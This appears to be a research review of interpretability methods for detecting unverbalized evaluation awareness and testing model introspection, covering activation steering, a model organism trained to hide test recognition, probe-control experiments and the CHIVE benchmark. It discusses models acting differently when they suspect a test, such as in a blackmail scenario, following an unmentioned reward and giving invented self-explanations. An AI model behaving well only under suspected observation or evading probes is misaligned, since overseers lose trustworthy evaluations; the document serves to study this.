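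Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was in a test. The researchers therefore chose three manipulations that should strengthen or weaken that belief, and checked whether the NLA's output moved in the same direction.

To measure awareness in each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then graded whether each description referred to a benchmark or test, rather than merely describing the task. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a coding benchmark, but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". A transcript was classed as aware if the grader counted at least one of its 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

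One flagged description is enough to count a transcript, so the measure is very sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and these errors were independent, it would flag about 40% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The actual rate on ordinary traffic was far lower, so false alarms must be much rarer than 1%. But the percentages depend on using 50 tokens, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test a fifth of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the percentages only to compare conditions.

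**Tests compared with ordinary use.** The researchers applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and several kinds of ordinary traffic. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it might be in a test.

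With only 50 coding transcripts, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence. In both false alarms, the users were discussing evaluations, so the NLA probably picked up the topic of the text.

The blackmail test was the only one in which Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and there the NLA measure was lower than the rate of voiced suspicion. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response that runs to thousands, so it can easily miss the passage where the model voices its suspicion. But the NLA descriptions at tokens right next to such passages didn't mention a test either, though an ordinary reader of the transcript would have noticed the suspicion.

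The researchers steered the model with a vector computed from the difference in activations between a prompt telling the model it was being tested and a matched control prompt. They added this vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of an activation, while the model answered prompts from six evaluations. On all six, adding the vector raised NLA-measured awareness of being tested, and subtracting it lowered that awareness. The six included two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model never voiced any awareness.

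They also reanalysed older transcripts from nine alignment evaluations, in which they had only subtracted the vector. On six of the evaluations, awareness was already near zero and could barely fall further. On the other three, both the NLA measure and spoken awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

Claude rewrote the user prompts in eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, one GPQA question gives the results of a chemical analysis and four lettered compounds to choose from. In the rewritten version, a user says they have just made a compound in the lab and asks which of the four it is. NLA-measured awareness was equal or lower on the rewritten prompts in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

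### Which of these results a text-only reader could match

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the NLA measure with spoken awareness, which stayed near zero on most evaluations. This shows that the NLA reports something the model doesn't say. However, the grader for spoken awareness looked only for statements by the model, so it isn't an input-only baseline. An input-only baseline would have a text-only reader guess from the same transcript whether it came from a test.

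| Manipulation | Reader of the prompt | Reader of the whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with ordinary use | Would pass | Would pass |
| Steering | Would fail | Could pass if the steering changes the response |
| More realistic prompts | Would pass | Would pass |

Language models are good at telling tests from ordinary use. Devbunova cites Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that leading models separated the two kinds of transcript with an AUC of about 0.83. Realism edits are meant to make a prompt look less like a test, and a separate Claude model that read both versions often judged the edited one more realistic. A reader that sees only the text should therefore also be less likely to suspect a test after the edits. In both cases, the NLA could have got its answer from traces of the prompt.

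The steering result is harder to explain this way because the prompts stayed the same. But Opus 4.6 wrote its responses under steering, so the responses could have changed. On the three alignment evaluations where spoken awareness also fell, a reader of the transcript would have noticed the drop. On MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the model voiced no awareness in either condition, so a reader would need subtler clues, such as a change in tone or caution.

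Steering does show up in the text that other models write. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) steered open models with a vector built from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". A language model then scored each output from 0 to 3 for how strongly it showed awareness of a test. Steering raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The effect on Opus 4.6 may well have been smaller, because the paper used up to ten times the steering strength, though at only one layer at a time.

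Researchers could close this gap by keeping the response fixed as well. They would take a response the model wrote without steering, run the model over it again with the vector added, and have the NLA describe the new activations. Both runs would use the same text, so any difference in the descriptions would have to come from the vector.

Even this wouldn't show that the NLA had detected a belief. The vector comes from a prompt that announces a test, so it may partly reflect the announcement, including its wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared directions built from different phrasings of the idea that the model is being evaluated. These were much less alike than two directions built from the same phrasing with different examples. If the NLA measure rises with one vector, researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with vectors from several phrasings,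 preferably including some that imply a test without using the word "test".

### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor of an NLA also makes it possible to test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. The verbalizer describes the activation h at one token.
2. The researcher edits the description.
3. The reconstructor turns the original and the edited description into vectors, and the researcher subtracts the first from the second to get Δ.
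4. The researcher adds this difference to the target's activation at the same token, scaled by a strength α, and lets the target continue:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

In their first example, Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests the model plans its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. At high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

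The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The choice of layer matters here, as it does with injected concepts. Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

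The result shows that the activation at the line break can influence the rhyme. But the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector may make that word more likely regardless of what the model was planning.

The second example avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the last character of the code, and averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions. Adding this average at that character made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't specify which number to give, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that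 comes before the choice. They also note that the model's preference for even numbers changes with small details of the prompt, and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker interpretation, in which adding the vector may work like adding a sentence to the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. Opus 4.6 would then be following a new instruction. The experiment would show that information about the reward influences the choice, but the original state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

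Evidence from a smaller model supports this reading. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and used edited descriptions to change how the model reasons about mathematics. Such models often write "Wait" and then check their work. Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of a description, which predicts the next words, with a fixed sentence predicting either that the model will double-check or that it will continue. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began with doubt after a single edit.

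| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| From the edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit changed the model's next step in the direction its wording suggests, and the random vector had little effect. But the edit predicting doubt also worked where the model had not been about to doubt anything. The reconstructor can therefore put a new idea into the model, so a successful edit doesn't show that the verbalizer had correctly described what was there before. It doesn't support the rest of the description either. In one of Vitenko's examples, the NLA quotes a sentence that the model never wrote. That sentence appears in both versions of the description, so most of its effect should cancel out in the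 subtraction.

Vitenko also averaged the continuation edits from 35 places in one solution into a single vector and added it throughout the model's reasoning on other problems. Vectors built from other solutions pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999 (1 means identical). Rewording the fixed sentence changed the direction more, with an average similarity of 0.754, so that sentence seems to determine the vector more than the particular activations do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vector shortened the model's output by 45.8%. An ordinary prompt asking for concise solutions shortened it by 34.9% and reduced accuracy less.

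An edit's wording isn't always a good guide to its effect, either. Vitenko used the same method to average the edits predicting doubt, but the resulting vector didn't detectably increase doubt. Reversing the continuation vector did increase it, and at low strength almost doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs.

Vitenko describes the control missing here, giving the reconstructor hand-written texts that don't depend on any activation. For the reward experiment, these could be "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalised", which anyone could write after reading the system prompt. If the difference between them steers Opus 4.6 as well as the edited descriptions do, the verbalizer's description contributed nothing to the result. If the edited descriptions work better, they probably contain information about the model's state that the hand-written texts lack.

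### Belief, artificiality and format

Šekrst and Geld raise a similar objection to the study of evaluation awareness. They accept that some state in Opus 4.6 tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that encodes "this prompt is artificial" or "this looks like a benchmark question" would respond to all three manipulations as a belief would. It would be stronger on evaluations and weaker after realism edits, and a vector from a prompt that announces a test could easily strengthen it. The NLA might find this state and wrongly describe it as a suspicion of being in a test.

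The grading rule makes the objection more serious, because it counts "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. A model can recognise the style of a question without believing that the user is running a test, since a student might paste the same question into a chat while revising for an exam. The realism edits often remove the lettered options and add a reason for asking, which changes both the style and how much the question seems like a test. In Devbunova's probe experiment, format alone was enough for user messages to be classified as evaluations.

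To check whether a tool measures Opus 4.6's belief that it is being tested or only the prompt's format, researchers could give the model exam questions with convincing signs of real use, and casual requests with signs of a test. A tool that measures belief should respond to those signs rather than to the layout. But a tool that reads only the text could respond to them too, so the experiment also needs cases where the text looks much the same but the model's belief differs. Researchers would need an independent record of what the model believed in those cases.

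Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that provides such a record. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to leave both the symbol and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. Researchers can then check whether a tool predicts the symbol from earlier activations. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words. All were built on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol means, and none predicted it reliably. They did not test an NLA.

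The symbol isn't a perfect record of what the model believes. When the system prompt identified the model as one trained to use the symbol, the model produced it on 99.7% of MMLU's exam questions but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The model may therefore be responding largely to the exam format. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation.

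The most useful comparison for an NLA would be within a single benchmark where the symbol appears in only some responses. On BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, it appeared in 63.2% of them. If an NLA's descriptions predicted which responses contained the symbol better than a text-only reader could, a general reaction to benchmark questions would not explain the NLA's advantage.

Opus 4.6 has no such symbol, but researchers can still test rival descriptions by their effects on its behaviour. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a single claim, checking whether the reconstruction changes, and then steering the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. In the blackmail test, one edit could change "the model believes this is a test" to "the model believes this is real", and another could change "this scenario seems artificial" to "this scenario seems natural". If Opus 4.6 behaves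 well only because it suspects a test, the first edit should make blackmail more likely than the second does. Researchers should run the hand-written control for both edits. They should also try adding "this is real" to the prompt, since a vector that has the same effect as that sentence may only be giving the model the same information.

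## Whether models know themselves better than an outside observer does

To judge a self-report, researchers have a second model, the observer, predict the same fact about the target, and count only the difference as self-knowledge:

self-advantage = target's accuracy about itself − observer's accuracy about the target

For a fair comparison, the observer needs the same evidence as the target. Questions about a single conversation require that conversation, and questions about the target's habits require a record of its behaviour on other prompts, usually supplied as training data. If researchers have trained the target to describe itself, they should train the observer on the same descriptions. Otherwise, the observer may do worse only because it lacks that training.

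The observer should also resemble the target. If two assistants predict which fruit a third would name, the one that would name the same fruit itself has an advantage. A target resembles itself perfectly, so even without using any information about its own state, it can predict its answers better than a model from another family. The strictest comparison therefore uses a near-copy of the target, with equal training, as the observer.

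### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) trained models to answer hypothetical questions about themselves, such as what the second character of their output would be in response to a given prompt. To find the correct answer, they gave the model that prompt and recorded its reply. The outside observers were other models, fine-tuned on the same record of behaviour as the model being predicted.

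Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Both had trained on the same facts about Llama, so extra data can't explain the gap of about 17 points. Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning and found that it still predicted itself accurately, so it hadn't just memorised a description of its old behaviour.

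The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself: it works out what it would reply and reports a property of that reply. This needn't involve anything sophisticated. In the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the study, one of the researchers writes that it is easy to run experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves. The method also failed on long outputs. This is expected if the model simulates itself, because it can't work through a long reply before it writes the first word of its prediction. Unfortunately, auditors are mostly interested in long replies and complex tasks.

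The comparison gives both models equal training in predicting Llama, but it doesn't control for how similar each model is to Llama. Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data, and Llama may predict Llama better because it tends to produce the same answers.

### Observers that are nearly identical

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made that criticism and designed a test that controls for similarity. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so its preference can be measured directly:

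ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of the two possible answers. If model A can access its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches model B's, even when B is almost the same as A.

The 21 open models had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some differed only in their random seed, the random numbers from which training starts. Song, Mahowald and Hu analyzed the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. Even within one model, the correlation between the two preferences never exceeded 0.25. Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. After controlling for how closely two models' direct preferences agreed,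 the researchers found that the match within a model was slightly weaker than expected.

A second experiment tested models on which of two words better continues a text. The texts included nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, which have no right answer that could make all the models agree. The result was the same as in the first experiment.

This is strong evidence against using such questions to measure what a model has learned about grammar. It is weaker evidence about introspection, because the questions are about English, not the model. A model can correctly pick the better English sentence without using information about which one it would be more likely to write. These models also had no training in reporting on themselves, unlike the models that Binder and colleagues trained to do so.

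### Explaining one's own features

Self-prediction concerns a model's outputs. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also have an advantage in explaining their own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B and of other models to explain features of Llama-3.1-8B. Each feature was a direction in its activations found by a sparse autoencoder, and the explainers had to describe the text that activates it. All the explainers learned from the same kind of reference descriptions.

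Another model used each description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token of a text. The scores in the table are the correlations between predicted and actual responses, multiplied by 100. The last two columns show scores for vectors unlike those the explainers were trained on.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations | Differences between two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
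| Llama-3.1-8B, the target's own copy | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random adapter | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned adapter | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |

The target's own copy beat Qwen on all three tests. It also beat the much larger Llama on the last two, but the larger model matched it on features when using the aligned adapter. The target's copy did not do clearly better on any test than Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture and slightly different original training. The advantage is therefore shared by models similar to the target.

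Part of the advantage of the target's copy evidently comes from receiving vectors in a familiar format. The 70-billion-parameter model's activations have a different length from the target's, so it needs an adapter to convert the vectors. Training the adapter beforehand to align the two models' activations raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The target's copy also learned faster. On a separate measure, similarity to the reference descriptions, it had reached 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen had reached 35%.

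In another task, the explainer had to predict what would happen to the target's answer if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from another prompt. For example, the target might be completing "Paris is the capital of" when it receives activations from the same sentence about Rome. Each model predicted its own outcomes better than the other model did. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen's predictions were exactly right in 64.0% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B's in 54.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%.

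Without the inserted activation, the two self-explainers scored 59.9% and 45.2%, still better than the outside models that received it. So most of their advantage didn't depend on reading the activation. An explainer that knows the same facts as the target and makes the same mistakes can often predict the target's answer without it. Li, Guo and colleagues didn't test a sibling model on this task.

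Their third task was to predict how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen predicted itself exactly in 62.7% of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen in only 14.6%. But Qwen also predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself (33.1% compared with 18.2%), so an auditor of Llama would get better predictions from Qwen. Li, Guo and colleagues still see privileged access here, because each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. That pattern does suggest that some match between explainer and target helps.

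### Sampling temperature

Comşa and Shanahan gave an example of introspection in which a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with two GPT and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game).

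All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the subject was fictional. They were judging the style of the text, which any reader can do.

The researchers then compared three ways of guessing the temperature: the model that wrote the sentence reflected on it in the same conversation, the same model judged it in a new conversation, or a different model judged it. None did better than chance, and reflection was no more accurate than judgement by another model. The study therefore doesn't support the claim of Aoki and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that an outside model can infer the temperature.

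One objection is that a model could not have passed this test by introspection, because no activation encodes the temperature when the model picks a word. If so, the failure is weak evidence about whether models can report states that their activations do encode, such as how they have classified a user.

This objection is largely right, but a model could still infer its temperature indirectly. A high temperature makes improbable words more common, so a model rereading its sentence could compare each word with its own predictions, which it can access better than a model from another family can. But a short sentence gives little evidence of this kind, and a request for something crazy changes which words are probable. Long passages of ordinary text would be a fairer test. The study undermines a particular claim about temperature and shows how easily a model can base a self-report on the text.

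### Injected concepts

When researchers change a model's activations and leave the text alone, they can easily rule out that an outside observer could answer as well from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey took the activation from a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting vector to one layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the reply.

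A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model discovered the concept by reading its own output. In one such failure, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the next sentence, and only then noticed that something was odd.

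Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations:

- The vectors might make the model say "yes" to anything. They did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".
- The model might claim a detection to have an excuse for talking about the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.
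- The model might mistake the injection for text in the prompt. Models could often name a concept injected over a sentence and still copy the sentence word for word.

The ability depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would have to ask this kind of open question. The model can also deny an injected thought in a reply that shows its effect. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

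In another experiment, Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept it as intended. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the injected vector caused the difference. But the vector might work like an earlier mention of bread and make the word seem less out of place, even if the model has no record of an intention.

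### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

To succeed in Lindsey's main test, a model must both notice an injection and name the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured these abilities separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, although these checks had just 30 and 50 trials.

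Stricter controls for a tendency to say "yes" showed that, at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when asked about a different model as when asked about itself, so its answers there can't count as self-knowledge. At other layers, it reported its own injections more often. Yet even at one of these layers, it said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below its rate of reporting injections, so it does seem to detect some injections, but a simple check for yes-bias would have missed much of this bias.

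When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases, whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, and one of the two most common words in the false alarms of a version of Claude Opus 4 that Lindsey tested. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, more of their wrong guesses would probably be related to it.

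Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. On their account, some guesses are correct because the injection makes the model more likely to produce the injected word. Two further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was at the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at one layer. The evidence is good for these two models, but doesn't establish that Claude names concepts in the same way.

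Training can improve a model's ability both to detect a vector injected into its activations and to name the concept the vector represents. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts absent from the training data, with no false alarms. A model trained this way is something like an explainer of its own activations. But its performance may still depend on the kind of vector it was trained on, and an injected vector can be much stronger and simpler than the activations that ordinary text produces.

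Detecting that something is unusual would help little with the hospital message. The auditor wants to know which profession the target represented, and a representation of a doctor may have nothing unusual about it.

### Controlling an internal score

Some researchers ask whether a model can change an internal state on purpose, which might let it evade probes. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models example sentences labelled by a probe for moral content, then asked for a new sentence that matched one of the labels. The probe's output moved in the requested direction. Aoki and colleagues point out that a model can move the output by writing a kind sentence, and that an observer can infer the label's meaning from the examples.

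Their own version removes that shortcut because the model must repeat a fixed sentence and the text doesn't reveal what the score measures. They tested four Llama and Qwen models for 50 turns per sentence, with probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths. High scores rewarded one end of the probe's scale in one condition and the opposite end in another, and in a third the scores were random.

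If the models controlled the score, scores in the first two conditions should have diverged. In the example Aoki and colleagues present in detail, positive sentiment rose in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Of the 120 comparisons, which covered both the probes and the models' own judgements of the sentence, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small. More than half of the significant results were for sentiment, while only eight of the 40 comparisons for truth were significant.

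Forty-five is far more than chance would produce, but these differences may not reflect control. High scores are a form of praise, and praise might make a model's activations more positive. If a sentence already leaned positive, the model would receive high scores in the first condition and low ones in the second, and its activations in the two conditions would diverge even if it made no attempt to control them. This would also explain why sentiment gave the clearest results. Researchers could test this explanation by replaying the scores from one session in another, so that the model received the same praise but its activations no longer affected the scores.

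The experiment is designed so that success would be informative, but Aoki and colleagues acknowledge that failure could just mean the task was too hard.

### Untrained observers and untrained reports

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compared models without training any of them to predict themselves. Their benchmark has four tasks: a model must predict a particular word of its own reply, predict what it would choose after reasoning about an ethical dilemma, identify which version of a question produced one of its replies, and write clues from which a new copy of itself can guess a secret word. On average, models did significantly better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021).

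The observers here were not trained on the target's behaviour and were not especially similar to it. They could do worse than the target at predicting its answers because they would have answered differently themselves. Binder and colleagues partly address this problem by training the observer on the target's behaviour, and Song, Mahowald and Hu address it directly by using near-identical models. Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which models give varied answers, so that a model could not succeed by guessing a common answer. But this also makes a dissimilar observer less useful as a control, because its own answer is a poorer guide to the target's.

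The result on ethical dilemmas has a similar weakness. When GPT-5.2 was asked to predict its eventual choice without written reasoning, its predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its direct answers were. But the request may have made it consider the dilemma more carefully, and an observer could benefit from the same prompt. When they separately analyzed Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that the prediction prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis.

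*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes the opposite approach, in which researchers gave models something new to know about themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked the models how they had solved them. In one task, the model had to look up the numbers for two symbols in a table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour listed for the result. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so a model that had learned the task should have been able to report a step that an outsider couldn't find in the prompt.

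The models usually invented wrong reasons. They did the same on a small board game made up for the study, where a piece could capture only from certain squares. Even when the researchers trained them on the game with written reasoning, the models learned to make good moves but not to state the rules.

In a version of the lookup task that used addition, the trained models often stated the correct rule. This looked like a success, but the researchers later found that the models had guessed the rule about as often before any training. A copy of the target model that has never learned the task is therefore a useful simple observer. It is easy to run and gives a closely matched control for claims about learned behaviour.

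The training was narrow, and heavy training on chess made the models worse at explaining anything about chess. Some failures may therefore reflect a damaged ability to explain more than a lack of self-knowledge. Both models are also small by current standards.

### What remains after a fair comparison

| Claimed self-knowledge | Observer trained equally? | Close relative of the target tested? | Advantage for the target |
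|---|---|---|---|
| Its own short answers (Binder and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its own features (Li, Guo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not over the close relative |
| Effects of replaced activations (Li, Guo and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, 7 to 10 points |
| Its own word probabilities (Song, Mahowald and Hu) | Neither trained | Yes | No |
| Its own replies and choices (Naphade and colleagues) | Neither trained | No | Yes |
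| An injected concept (Lindsey) | Neither trained | Unnecessary, since the text is unchanged | Yes, in a minority of trials |

No study has yet shown a model predicting or describing its own ordinary behaviour or activations better than an observer that was both closely similar and equally trained. Only the feature task included such an observer, and there the model's advantage disappeared. The injection results pass this test because even a perfect copy of the model, given the same text without the injected vector, would have no evidence of the injection. These results most firmly support the claim that some models can detect a strong artificial disturbance.

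Binder and colleagues' result is the most important one to retest. The obvious observer for the retest is a model that differs from the target only in its random seed and is fine-tuned on the same record of the target's behaviour. If the target still predicted its own behaviour better than the observer did, its advantage would come from something particular to its own weights.

It is less clear what it would mean if a closely related model matched the target at answering questions about the target. Song, Mahowald and Hu treat similarity between models as a confound to remove, while Li, Guo and colleagues treat similar activations as the source of privileged access. Both can be right, because a target might answer by simulating itself, and a close relative might match it by running nearly the same simulation. The target's report would then depend on its internal computation, as an introspective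 report should, but an auditor could get the same information from the relative. This would help if the auditor suspected the target of lying, because the relative might not have the same motive to lie.

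## Predicting naturally occurring behaviour with and without the tools

When researchers plant a secret or inject a vector, they know the correct answer, but auditors of ordinary assistants often want to explain behaviour that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on such questions with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated method. Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles, one of the tools tested.

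Nobody knows the cause of most naturally occurring behaviour, so the researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. This standard is called counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a misleading variable name caused a model's coding mistake, renaming the variable should prevent the mistake.

### From an odd reply to a checkable claim

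CHIVE has four steps:

1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that settles whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. Opus 4.6 looks for the cause in 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every response.
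4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation that Opus 4.6 proposes.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus 4.6 renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the usual meanings of "max" and "min".

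Each experiment can be turned into a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The researchers leave out the cases in between because chance variation between samples could decide the label. The table applies these thresholds to some of the randomNum experiments.

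| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | The claim would count as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Rename the parameters a and b | 3% | True |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | Neither |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The labels depend only on these measurements, so they are valid even if Opus 4.6's explanation is wrong. The false claims are hypotheses that Opus 4.6 proposed for testing, so they are hard to dismiss as implausible. Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with vague mechanisms, claims that failed when an agent repeated the experiment, and claims whose edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

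### Predictions with and without a tool

A predictor, in the main tests Claude Opus 4.8, receives the transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. This is the transcript-only baseline. Other predictors can also call one tool up to five times:

- With an activation oracle, the predictor chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about its activations.
- With an NLA, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call and gets a description of the activation at each.
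- With a sparse autoencoder, it chooses tokens in the same way and gets short descriptions of the 15 strongest features in each activation.

The predictors could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would be running the experiment or something close to it. The table shows the AUC for claims about Gemma (guessing gives 0.5).

| The predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
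|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| An activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| An NLA as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| A sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini substantially worse. The tools also did not help Opus 4.8 with claims about Qwen3-8B, whether or not Qwen wrote out its reasoning first.

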